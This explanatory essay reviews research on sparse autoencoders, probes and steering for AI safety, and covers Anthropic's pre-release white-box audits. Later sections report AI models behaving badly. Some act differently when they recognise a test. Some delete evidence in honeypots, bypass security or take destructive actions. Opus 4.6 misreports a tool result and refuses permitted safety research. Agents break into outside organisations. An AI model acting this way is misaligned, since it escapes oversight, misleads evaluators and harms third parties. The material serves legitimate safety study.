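Training therefore favours the first description, which is also the easiest for a person to read. But the penalty can also make an SAE leave out features that are present. Suppose a cooking question is only faintly harmful, with a strength of 0.3 instead of 3. Listing both features still gives a loss of 0.2. Leaving out "harmful" adds 0.09 to the error but removes 0.1 from the penalty, which lowers the loss to 0.19, so training favours an SAE that ignores the faint trace of harm.

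Researchers often grade a trained SAE by its "loss recovered". They run the language model on the same text three times: normally, with the activations at one layer removed, and with those activations replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. Each time they measure the language model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next word. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with the activations removed and 2.3 with the reconstruction. Removing the activations adds 10.0 to the loss, and using the reconstruction instead avoids 9.7 of that, so the loss recovered is 97 per cent.

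That sounds like a nearly perfect copy mostly because the comparison is with a deliberately broken model. The language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct next word. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.5 per cent, and a loss of 2.3 to 10 per cent. Closing a gap like this can take a lot of training. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI ran GPT-4 on the reconstructions of an SAE with 16 million features, and estimated that it then performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

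Even an estimate like that is an average over ordinary text, which contains few questions about poison, so it doesn't show whether the missing part includes the features that matter for safety.

Researchers also grade SAEs on how easy their features are to interpret. The grade depends on how well an AI system can predict, from an automatically written description of a feature, how strongly that feature will respond to other texts. Joshi and colleagues warn that these scores can be high even on random structure. DeepMind's team pointed out that the usual score also weights all features equally. An SAE could therefore score very well if it had thousands of interpretable features that each respond to one rare pair of words, even if a few uninterpretable features contributed nearly all of its output.

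### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*. They reasoned that if SAEs would ever help with problems as hard as spotting a deceptive model, they should already make something possible that wasn't easy before. They wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about, so they chose detecting whether a user means harm, and tested the detector on kinds of requests it had not seen in training.

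They expected SAEs to have an advantage here. An ordinary probe can use any pattern that separates harmful from harmless requests in the training data, including accidental ones. A probe limited to a few SAE features can pick up fewer accidental patterns, as long as those features correspond to real concepts such as danger or violence.

The experiments used Gemma 2 9B, a Google chat model with 9 billion parameters. The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests from one public collection and ordinary requests from another. The team added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests and also made requests that only look harmful, such as asking the model to count the words in a dangerous question. The 3,850 examples of unfamiliar data came from other collections, with two jailbreaks and two types of harmless but harmful-looking request that had not appeared in training.

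The team scored each detector by the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and about 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature did much worse and couldn't fit even the training examples. Probes that combined several features, up to 50, were nearly perfect on familiar data, but their scores fell more than the ordinary probe's on unfamiliar data, which was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

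The SAEs may have performed poorly because DeepMind had not trained them on the model's own conversations. The team trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half of the gap.

In another experiment, they trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. This lowered the probe's score by only about 0.002 on familiar data. On unfamiliar data, the score fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with the ones given extra chat training. A drop of 0.048 would take a nearly perfect probe down to about 0.95, so it would rank roughly one pair in 20 the wrong way round instead of one in 1,000. The reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent that only mattered when the requests changed.

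Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, thought the DeepMind team had drawn the wrong lesson from its probes. He argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, and that they might not, even with a perfect SAE that separated every concept clearly and missed none. The team partly agreed. It said that "harmful intent" may be a mixture of many concepts, or depend on the values of the people who labelled the data, and that it was now less sure what even an ideal SAE should achieve on this task.

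Marks's argument is a good objection to the results for probes with only a few features. It doesn't explain the reconstruction result, because that probe could use everything the SAE had kept. An SAE that lost nothing would reproduce the activations exactly, so the two probes would get the same score. The reconstruction result is therefore good evidence that these particular SAEs lost something important, but much weaker evidence about SAEs in general.

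The ordinary probe's success also matters for safety, because the probe uses model internals, takes very little compute to run, and did nearly perfectly on a task the team had tried to make hard. Smith and colleagues concluded that developers could already use such probes in many ways to monitor leading models. However, two new jailbreaks are a small sample of what attackers might try.

### Would SAEs do better on other classification tasks?

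A single task might have been a bad choice. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders on 113 tasks, such as identifying whether a headline had made the front page, whether one sentence logically followed from another, or whether a tweet was happy. The study is not fully independent of DeepMind's, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

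The researchers tested whether SAEs would help someone who already had other tools. They imagined a practitioner who trains classifiers on activations in five standard ways, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and uses it on new data. They then added SAE probes to the options and checked whether the practitioner's final results improved. This is a stricter test than looking for datasets on which some SAE wins, because with enough SAEs to choose from, one will usually win by luck, and a practitioner has to choose a method before seeing how it does on new data.

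With plenty of clean data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected little benefit under such easy conditions, so they also tested harder ones. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one of the two classes rare, or mislabeled up to half the examples. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these cases.

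They also changed the data between training and testing, as DeepMind had done, and ordinary probes again generalised better on average. For example, one SAE feature had a nearly perfect score of 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English texts, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the same texts. The researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to the English and not at all to the French. Nothing in its automatic description, "mentions of living rooms", indicated this. A monitor built on a feature with the same flaw would fail if somebody switched languages.

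Earlier research at Anthropic had found that SAE probes were slightly better at detecting biological misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues found no such advantage, and suspected that the difference came from how the probes were compared. Anthropic's SAE probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas theirs used only the values at the last token (a word or part of a word). When they copied Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2 to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to use the whole prompt.

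The companion post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that the team repeatedly got a promising result for SAEs, worked hard to find a strong baseline, and then saw the improvement disappear. They found this discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to outperform the baselines. Their experience is a reason to be careful with any claimed SAE success that has been tested only against a weak baseline.

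The same study compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. New designs in that period had steadily improved reconstruction, an older measure of progress. The newer designs also made slightly better probes, but the trend was too small to distinguish from chance.

### Steering a model's answers

SAE features can also serve as steering vectors, as in Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with other ways of controlling a model. Potts, whose defence of interpretability appeared in the previous section, was a co-author.

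The researchers chose two layers in each of two Gemma models and, for each layer, took 500 concepts from existing descriptions of SAE features. They then gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it include a concept in its answers. An AI judge gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the researchers combined the three marks using the harmonic mean. Marks of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores zero.

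In AxBench, asking the model to include the concept was the best way to steer it, followed by fine-tuning (further training). SAEs did worse than both, and worse than a simple steering vector, which is the average of the activations on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Methods that use the model's internals did better than the alternatives at detecting concepts, and the simple vector beat SAEs there too. AxBench also introduced a method that learns one direction per concept from 144 labelled examples, and it came close to fine-tuning at steering. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against SAEs than against steering vectors.

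Jørgensen and Hansen later argued that AxBench was unfair to SAEs because many of the features were mislabelled. If a feature labelled "baseball" really responds to something else, turning it up won't steer the model toward baseball, however good the SAE is. They relabelled features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange question-and-answer forums, where users tag their own posts, by matching each feature to the tag that best predicted when it was active. They kept the 50 best matches from each forum that also passed a test of how much the feature affected the model's output, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

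With the new labels, SAE steering scored far higher than in the original study. On several forums it roughly matched the score that Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, though prompting still scored higher. SAE steering still improved when Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the test of a feature's effect on output, which suggests that better labels accounted for much of the improvement.

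This is the most important correction to the negative results so far, and it means that the original AxBench scores are not a good measure of what SAE features can do. But the comparison with LoRA is uneven, because the LoRA score came from the original concepts, while the SAEs had new ones chosen because they matched well. Prompting also improved with the new, simpler labels, so LoRA might have as well. The method also needs labelled data, and much of the appeal of SAEs was that they didn't need it.

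Jørgensen and Hansen describe SAE steering as controlled damage to the model. They don't recommend it for everyday use and consider it more useful to researchers who want to confirm what a feature means. They also note that prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Safety researchers are often interested in cases where instructions are not enough, such as stopping a model from noticing that it is being tested. Anthropic tried both SAE features and ordinary steering vectors for that purpose, and the SAE features did no better.

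### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer might use an SAE to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by finding the features for that knowledge and suppressing them. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried this on two small Gemma models in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They used the biology questions from a set designed as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons of mass destruction.

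Setting the relevant features to zero had little effect, so Farrell and colleagues had to push them to negative values, making the model's activations point away from those features. Changing individual biology features this way made the model fail some of the questions, with minimal side effects outside biology. To cover more topics, they had to change several features at once, which caused side effects at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method. They concluded that either the SAEs or the way of editing their features would have to improve before the approach could compete.

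*Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more favourable, and argues that unlearning does work when features are held at chosen values under certain conditions. Because any model will fail a biology test if enough features are suppressed, a developer would mainly need to know how much else the model forgets.

### Known and unknown targets

The DeepMind team made SAE research a lower priority because of its own experiment, the other failures, the flaws found in SAE features, and the fact that most successes were either narrow or a matter of discovery. The researchers thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which they beat the baselines. The team has since held that SAEs are good for discovering unexpected things in a model, but that someone who already knows what to look for should collect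 examples of it and use a simpler method.

The second half of that advice fits most of the evidence. Harmful intent, the 113 classification tasks, the AxBench concepts and the biology questions all involved known targets, and simpler methods usually worked better. The best counterexample is a study by Nguyen and colleagues on detecting personal information. Their SAE-based classifiers beat the alternatives overall but lost on English-only data, so any advantage seems to depend on text in other languages. This is surprising because the "living room" feature failed in French. Some SAE features evidently carry over between languages and others don't, so a developer would have to test the ones it planned to use.

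There is less evidence for the first half of the advice, that SAEs are good at discovery. DeepMind's example came from preparing the harmful-intent data, when one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests turned out to respond to question marks. The harmless data contained questions and the harmful data contained only instructions, so a detector could have succeeded by using punctuation. The team corrected this and similar flaws before running its tests. That probably helped the ordinary probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcuts, so the published comparison somewhat understates what the SAEs contributed.

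Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their data, but they also checked whether SAEs were necessary to find them. In one dataset, a feature that responded to punctuation distinguished AI-written text from human text surprisingly well, because the AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. It also responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have found the flaw without an SAE.

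SAEs kept more of an advantage on a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, yet many of the sentences it picked out were labelled grammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with a quarter of the labels. An ordinary probe could also reveal the labelling errors. But on the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than the probe, presumably because the probe had been trained on the wrong labels. This could matter for safety, where reliable labels for things like deception are hard to get.

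The most interesting discovery was a set of features in the language model itself that seemed to mark whether it recognised a person, film or place. Javier Ferrando and colleagues, including members of DeepMind's team, found them by comparing the features active on names the model knew facts about with those active on names it didn't. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the model decline questions it could normally answer, and turning up the "known" one made it invent facts about names it did not recognise. The search had used no examples of the model declining to answer, so the link to refusal was a real finding. It also gave researchers a lead on why models make things up. But the researchers had started with lists of known and unknown names, and a probe trained on the same lists might have found a similar direction.

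Auditing games, in which investigators look for a flaw planted in a model, test discovery more directly. SAEs have helped in one of these games, though Marks, who worked on it, later acknowledged that ordinary semantic search of the training data was also a good baseline.

Marks thinks discovering unexpected problems accounts for perhaps 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value. He puts more weight on cases where people know what they are worried about but can't collect data that isolates it. For instance, a model might report what it believes, or what it thinks a person wants to hear. When the two agree, as they usually will in the training data, nobody can use the examples to train a probe that tells which one the model is reporting.

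Marks and his colleagues had tested this idea on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and had come to rely on gender. They reviewed the SAE features it used and switched off those that looked related to gender, without needing any examples that broke the correlation between gender and profession. Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but he still thought few other methods could address the general problem. Another researcher doubted that the problem would come up much in practice, since anyone willing to put that much effort into interpretability could create better data instead.

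Unlike these smaller uses, enumerative safety requires an SAE to find everything, because it depends on checking a complete list of a model's features. Marks agreed that people who had hoped for this needed to change their minds substantially. Jørgensen and Hansen cite research showing that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features, so the contents of the list depend partly on chance. Marks had never counted on a complete list. He had treated SAEs as a fancy way of clustering activations, and he believed that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough and partial versions should be useful already.

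## Where have developers used model internals in safety decisions?

Sparse autoencoders did badly in most practical comparisons, but developers have used them, along with probes and steering vectors, to examine models before release. The most detailed accounts are in Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models to explain how they behaved in tests.

These audits are the strongest evidence that interpretability has helped with safety. The researchers studied the real product before its release, when the company could still have retrained the model or held it back. The main weakness is that Anthropic both built the models and reported the results. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments without access to the models' activations.

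### Claude Sonnet 4.5

When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, some of the results looked too good. One test used 100 "honeypots", invented situations in which a model could misbehave without being caught. In one, the model is a company's assistant that has been passing trade secrets to students. It learns that a scan may expose this and that it can delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11 per cent of the honeypots, and Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none. But Sonnet 4.5 wrote in more than 80 per cent of them that the situation looked like a test.

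The zero could mean that the model had become better behaved, or only better at spotting tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how the company's researchers tried to separate these explanations by making the model less aware of being tested.

To find what had changed during training, they first trained an SAE on an early version of the model and used it to compare that version with the final one. Several of the features whose activity had grown most on the honeypots and similar tests had to do with fakery, including one for fake or suspicious content, one for fiction and one for machine-generated text. Their activity on ordinary documents had hardly changed. For the honeypots, the researchers measured the features only on the prompts, so the features could not simply have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

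The researchers then collected 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features. They made the other four from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They recorded the activations at the end of each prompt and subtracted one set from the other, which cancels whatever the two prompts have in common. In a toy model, if the fictional prompt gave (1, 2, 0.5) and the real one gave (1, 0, 0.5), the difference would be (0, 2, 0).

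Finally, they reran the tests while subtracting one of these directions from the model's activations at every token. They chose the strength by trial and error, because subtracting too little had no effect and subtracting too much made the model write nonsense. They discarded any garbled responses.

| Test | Responses that mention testing (unsteered) | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered | Claude Sonnet 4 |
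|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 | – |

On the honeypots, all 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, and some made it misbehave. As a control, the researchers subtracted ten random SAE features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour was not simply the result of disturbing the model's activations.

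Google DeepMind's interpretability team later summarised the result as a rise in misalignment from 0 to roughly 8 per cent. That matches the card, but it is the largest effect of any direction on one test. Most of the other directions produced misalignment rates of 1 to 5 per cent, or had no effect. With 8 misaligned responses out of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent, and picking the largest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect.

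The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the DeepMind team's further claim that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Even under the most effective steering, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as Sonnet 4 on these tests. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, when steered, misbehaved considerably more than the final version did, and in some cases more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic's researchers concluded that the model had learned to recognise tests and had also improved in ways that didn't depend on recognising them. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, an independent news report, likewise found no sign in the results that the model was secretly misaligned.

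In the honeypot about trade secrets, the model without steering refused to delete the files and did not mention a test. When the researchers subtracted the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it deleted them. This suggests that awareness of being tested can affect what a model does even when its writing shows no sign of that awareness. However, the steered model deleted the files without any reasoning, which was unusual for it, and Anthropic acknowledged that the steering might simply have made it think less well.

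### Did the steering remove more than evaluation awareness?

The main problem with the experiment is that a direction may represent more than its label suggests. Suppose a toy model represents "this is a test" as (1, 0) and "behave ethically" as (0, 1), and a honeypot produces the activations (2, 2). Subtracting two units of "this is a test" leaves (0, 2). The activations still represent "behave ethically", so any misbehaviour would show what the model does when it doesn't detect a test. But suppose the researchers' direction is actually (1, 1), a mixture of the two. Subtracting two units of that leaves (0, 0), which removes "behave ethically" as well. The model may then misbehave because of the subtraction, even though it might never have done so in real use.

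The random features don't rule this out, because a random direction is unlikely to contain much of the model's ethics. Anthropic couldn't definitively rule it out either, but thought it less likely because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour and the SAE features didn't seem to encode ethics. The second reason is a little weaker than it sounds, because the feature for fake or suspicious content, one of the two with the broadest effects in a later experiment, also makes the model more likely to write the word "fraud". Suppressing that feature might make a model less alert to wrongdoing, whether or not the model classifies the situation as a test.

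Some other results count against this explanation. In one scenario, with that same feature suppressed, the model used private data that it was not allowed to use and wrote that it was breaking the rules, so it could evidently still recognise wrongdoing. In the financial crimes test, the unsteered model rarely mentioned testing. If the directions had removed the model's ethics directly, they should probably have caused some misbehaviour on that test too, but they caused none.

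The researchers also looked for the effect without steering. They checked whether four of the SAE features predicted which of 1,000 honeypot responses by the earlier version of the model were misaligned. The features predicted misalignment slightly better than chance among responses that didn't mention testing. This test avoids the problem of mixed directions because the researchers hadn't altered the activations, but the features explained only a small part of the differences in behaviour.

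### What steering added

Researchers didn't need model internals to discover that Sonnet 4.5 recognised tests, because it usually said so in its responses. They also confirmed this by exaggerating the differences between two models' output scores. If an older model gives the word "test" a score of 1 and the newer one gives it 2, the exaggerated version gives it 3. This version mentioned testing more often and earlier in its responses. The technique requires the models' output scores but not their activations.

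Steering gave the researchers an estimate of how much the model's awareness of being tested mattered. Anthropic concluded that it also needed tests that a model can't tell from real use, but these are hard to produce. DeepMind's team pointed out that the model could recognise text written by an AI system, which rules out most inexpensive ways of making such tests, and the team could not think of another method likely to do better than steering. Steering was also simple, because the directions made from pairs of prompts needed no SAE.

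The experiment did not stop Anthropic from releasing Sonnet 4.5, but it could have. If steering had raised the misalignment rate to 50 per cent, the company would have had good reason to distrust its other tests. A check can be worth running even if the result is reassuring. Anthropic recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety testing before release.

Black-box evidence, which comes from a model's output rather than its internals, was enough to change what Anthropic reported about its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes the system card passage in which Anthropic declined to publish full results from three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. Haiku 4.5 had often written that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in real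 situations.

### A change in how Anthropic trained Opus 4.5

The clearest decision to follow from the Sonnet 4.5 findings was a change to training. In the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic reported that it had removed the parts of training it suspected of increasing evaluation awareness. In particular, it never trained Opus 4.5 on prompts resembling honeypots. Anthropic cited both Sonnet 4.5's remarks about testing and the steering results as reasons for concern, so interpretability contributed to the decision. We can't tell how much, because the remarks alone might have led to the same change.

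The change only partly worked. An early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often than Sonnet 4.5, but the rate rose to a similar level during training. Anthropic suspected that the rise came from training the model to think harder about why a user might be asking for something, because one plausible reason is that the user is testing it.

The researchers then repeated the steering experiments and found much smaller effects. Steering made the model mention testing less, but it had no effect in two of the three extreme scenarios and slightly increased blackmail in the third. In longer simulated conversations, steering modestly increased misbehaviour, but steering with random features also caused a smaller increase. Steering along some directions made the model behave better on tests of deception and flattery.

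Anthropic inferred that evaluation awareness had less influence on Opus 4.5 than on Sonnet 4.5. That is plausible, but the company acknowledged that both the directions and the tests had changed. A smaller effect could mean that Opus 4.5's good behaviour depended less on recognising tests, or that the new directions captured less of how it recognised them.

One of these experiments was directly relevant to catastrophic risk. Before releasing a model, developers check whether it knows enough to help someone make a biological weapon, and a model that recognised the test might deliberately do badly. The researchers gave Opus 4.5 questions about laboratory biology while suppressing the directions for evaluation awareness and refusal. Its scores did not change significantly. This is some evidence that it was not hiding what it knew, though a model might hide knowledge in a way that neither direction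 captures.

### Investigating single incidents

Anthropic has also used model internals to work out why a model behaved oddly. During a test, an early version of Opus 4.5 searched the web for news about interpretability, and the AI system running the test returned fake articles claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model wrote the user a cheerful summary of progress in the field and didn't mention the articles.

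Anthropic examined the episode with an SAE of about 3 million features. A feature for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in text a model will read, was active on the fake articles. A feature for ignoring prompt injections and one the researchers had labelled "holding back one's true thoughts" were both active just before the model answered. The researchers concluded that the model had interpreted the articles as an attack and had learned in training to ignore attacks without comment, but that it also represented its silence as a kind of concealment. They found the same pattern in a number of the training transcripts they sampled.

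A black-box method gave nearly the same answer. The researchers had the model continue the transcript as the user, or write an analysis of it as if for a web page. The model usually identified the articles as fake, and 12 of 30 analyses raised the concern that the assistant had been uncooperative or deceptive. The SAE mainly added features that the researchers could look for across many other transcripts. Anthropic responded to the finding by calling for more research on how it trains models to resist prompt injections, but it did not delay the release.

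Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case where the features alone would have been misleading. The model used a tool for a calculation, and the tool returned the wrong answer, 492. The model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features for deception were active, so the researchers wondered whether the model was lying.

The researchers traced the connections between features that had led the model to report 491 when the tool had returned 492. The model had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, this earlier answer outweighed the tool's result. The deception features became active only after the model had written 491. The researchers concluded that the model had not set out to deceive anyone, but that it registered afterwards that its report was false. A monitor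 that looked only for deception features would have flagged the reply without showing that the cause was fairly innocent. The researchers probably could not have established this order of events from the model's outputs alone.

In another case, the internal evidence mostly confirmed the model's written reasoning. Opus 4.6 refused some reasonable requests to help with AI safety research, including one to make tests more realistic, which its written reasoning described as deceptive. Features for harmful and deceptive content were active on that request before the model started to answer, so the stated reason was probably the real one. Anthropic had worried that the model might be inventing an excuse, but found no features that suggested this. Opus 4.6 refused 14 per cent of such requests, down from around 60 per cent for the previous models.

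### Reading activations as text

The Opus 4.6 audit also used an activation verbaliser, which Anthropic called an activation oracle. The researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.6 to turn the model's activations at a single token into a few paragraphs of English. In one demonstration, the model read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the first line of a rhyming couplet. From the activations at the end of the line, the verbaliser wrote that this was a comic children's rhyme and that the next line was probably about a rabbit. The gist was useful, but the details were unreliable. The verbaliser also misquoted the line and speculated that the text came from a casual blog.

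In May 2026 Anthropic published research on verbalisers it called natural language autoencoders. They work much like an SAE, but use text instead of a list of features. One model describes the activations in words, and another reconstructs the activations from that description alone. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction is poor. Machine Herald (2026), an online news site, reports that the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations of three Claude models. As with SAEs, the missing part could matter for safety, and even a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every sentence in the description is true.

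Noqta's *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audit of Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The Opus 4.6 system card gives an example. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues published an experiment in which a fictional company, Jones Foods, wanted Claude to play down concerns about animal welfare. When a prompt was formatted like the experiment's, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes mentioned the company's instructions, even though the prompt didn't contain them. The final version no longer did this, but when the researchers applied the method to one of its ordinary-looking answers, the descriptions still mentioned Jones Foods and December 2024, the month the experiment was published.

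Nobody could have learned this by reading the answer. But the verbaliser was a version of Opus 4.6 and probably knew about the experiment, so it could have recognised the unusual format from the activations and added the company's name from its own memory. The finding would be more convincing if a different method also supported it.

The need for such tools has grown, because what models write about testing has become a poor guide to what they can recognise. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested an early version of Opus 4.6 and allowed Anthropic to publish the results:

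| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognised a single interaction as an evaluation when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picked out the evaluation from a pair of conversations when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |

The model's ability to recognise a test roughly tripled while its remarks about being tested fell by about four-fifths, so counting the remarks alone would have wrongly suggested that evaluation awareness had fallen. The institute found the increase by asking the model, which takes much less effort than training a verbaliser. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not have been thinking about it during the test, and only internal evidence is likely to show whether it was.

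Another outside group, Apollo Research, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6. It saw no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments. Anthropic still released the model, reporting some increases in misaligned behaviour in specific areas but judging none serious enough to affect the decision.

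### Routine monitoring in 2026

By the time of Opus 4.6, Anthropic was also using SAE features to monitor part of the training process. Researchers chose features for evaluation awareness, deception and distress, tracked them on a sample of training transcripts, and had Claude review the flagged transcripts. In one stage of training, the features correctly detected evaluation awareness in roughly one in 1,000 transcripts. Researchers identified a few kinds of training exercise that tended to trigger it, including one intended to discourage flattery in long emotional conversations. However, in most of these transcripts the model also wrote that it might be in a test, so a text search would have found many of them.

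Anthropic used a similar system for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it announced in April 2026. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the relevant part of the system card, the system flagged transcripts in which a feature's activity was in the top 1 per cent. These included cases of strategic manipulation, bypassing security measures, and breaking rules while features associated with guilt were active. In one case, a feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active when the model proposed emptying files instead of deleting them. A person reading quickly might see nothing wrong with emptying a file, so this case shows better than most how model internals can provide a warning that the text alone might not.

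The researchers also tested what made the model take destructive actions. Steering it toward positive emotions made it deliberate less and take such actions more often. This finding may be useful for training, because developers generally want a cheerful assistant.

The most important release decision of this period was Anthropic's choice not to release Mythos Preview to the general public. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, did not require this, and its assessment under that policy had rated catastrophic risk as low. If the white-box findings had led to the decision, that would be strong evidence for interpretability, but no clear link between the two is known. Nine days later, the company released Claude Opus 4.7, and by then it was presenting white-box monitoring as an established part of its audits.

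Later audits have also produced findings without obviously changing a release. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned more often than other recent models that it was being tested. Anthropic kept its overall rating of alignment risk at "very low", though it considered the risk higher than for the models before Mythos Preview.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal representations indicated it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive. Clearer instructions may be enough for a model that doesn't realise it is breaking a rule, but a model that breaks one knowingly needs different training. The card also says that the model's written reasoning was denser and harder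 to interpret than that of earlier models. If that continues, reading the reasoning will become less useful as a black-box alternative to examining model internals.

No comparably detailed series of white-box audits is known from OpenAI, which has put more public emphasis on monitoring its models' written reasoning.

### Probes that screen conversations

Developers also use probes to monitor models after release, which affects what a deployed system does more directly than any audit.

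Probes appeal to developers mainly because they need little extra compute. The model already computes its activations to answer. If a layer has 5,000 activations, a linear probe needs about 5,000 multiplications per token, whereas a separate monitoring model with 9 billion parameters needs roughly 9 billion. A developer can therefore run a probe on all traffic and use the larger monitor only on the conversations that the probe flags.

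*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to block dangerous requests, such as those for help with making weapons. A lightweight stage screens every exchange, and a stronger stage re-examines the suspicious ones. The system combines linear probes with separate classifiers that read the text. It needed about one-fortieth of the computing power of the baseline, a single strong classifier that read every exchange. It refused 0.05 per cent of real traffic, so it wrongly blocked at most one exchange in 2,000.

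Google has deployed probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini, using findings from Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The research focused on requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes often failed when the data changed in ways that are common in real use. The change from short to very long inputs was especially difficult, because probes could miss a few harmful sentences among thousands of harmless ones. The researchers designed new probes to deal with this, but no design was enough without varied training data. Combining a probe with a language model that checked some of the cases gave the best balance of accuracy and cost.

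These systems meet several of the critics' conditions. They run on leading models, the researchers compared them with other methods, and they affect what happens to real requests. But a low refusal rate mostly shows that a system rarely gets in the way of honest users. To estimate how much the system reduces catastrophic risk, researchers would need to know how many people with the means to cause a catastrophe would otherwise have got decisive help from the model, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

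It is also debatable how much credit mechanistic interpretability deserves for these probes. Barez and colleagues trace the popularity of probes to language research in the mid-2010s, when researchers used them to check whether a network's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length. The deployed probes don't require finding a circuit or decomposing a model into features. But researchers from interpretability teams did much of the work to make them reliable.

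### The incidents of summer 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents under test broke into the systems of outside organisations. On 16 July Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack from a few days earlier. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests that went back to April (Anadolu Agency, July 2026).

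The best-known evidence about these incidents is behavioural. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the OpenAI agents' actions, written reasoning and collaboration, and found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly also because of its behaviour. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits, according to Reuters (September 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. This evidence does not establish that a probe, a steering vector or a verbaliser helped to detect the break-ins, explain them or decide the fate of GPT-6.1 Astra.

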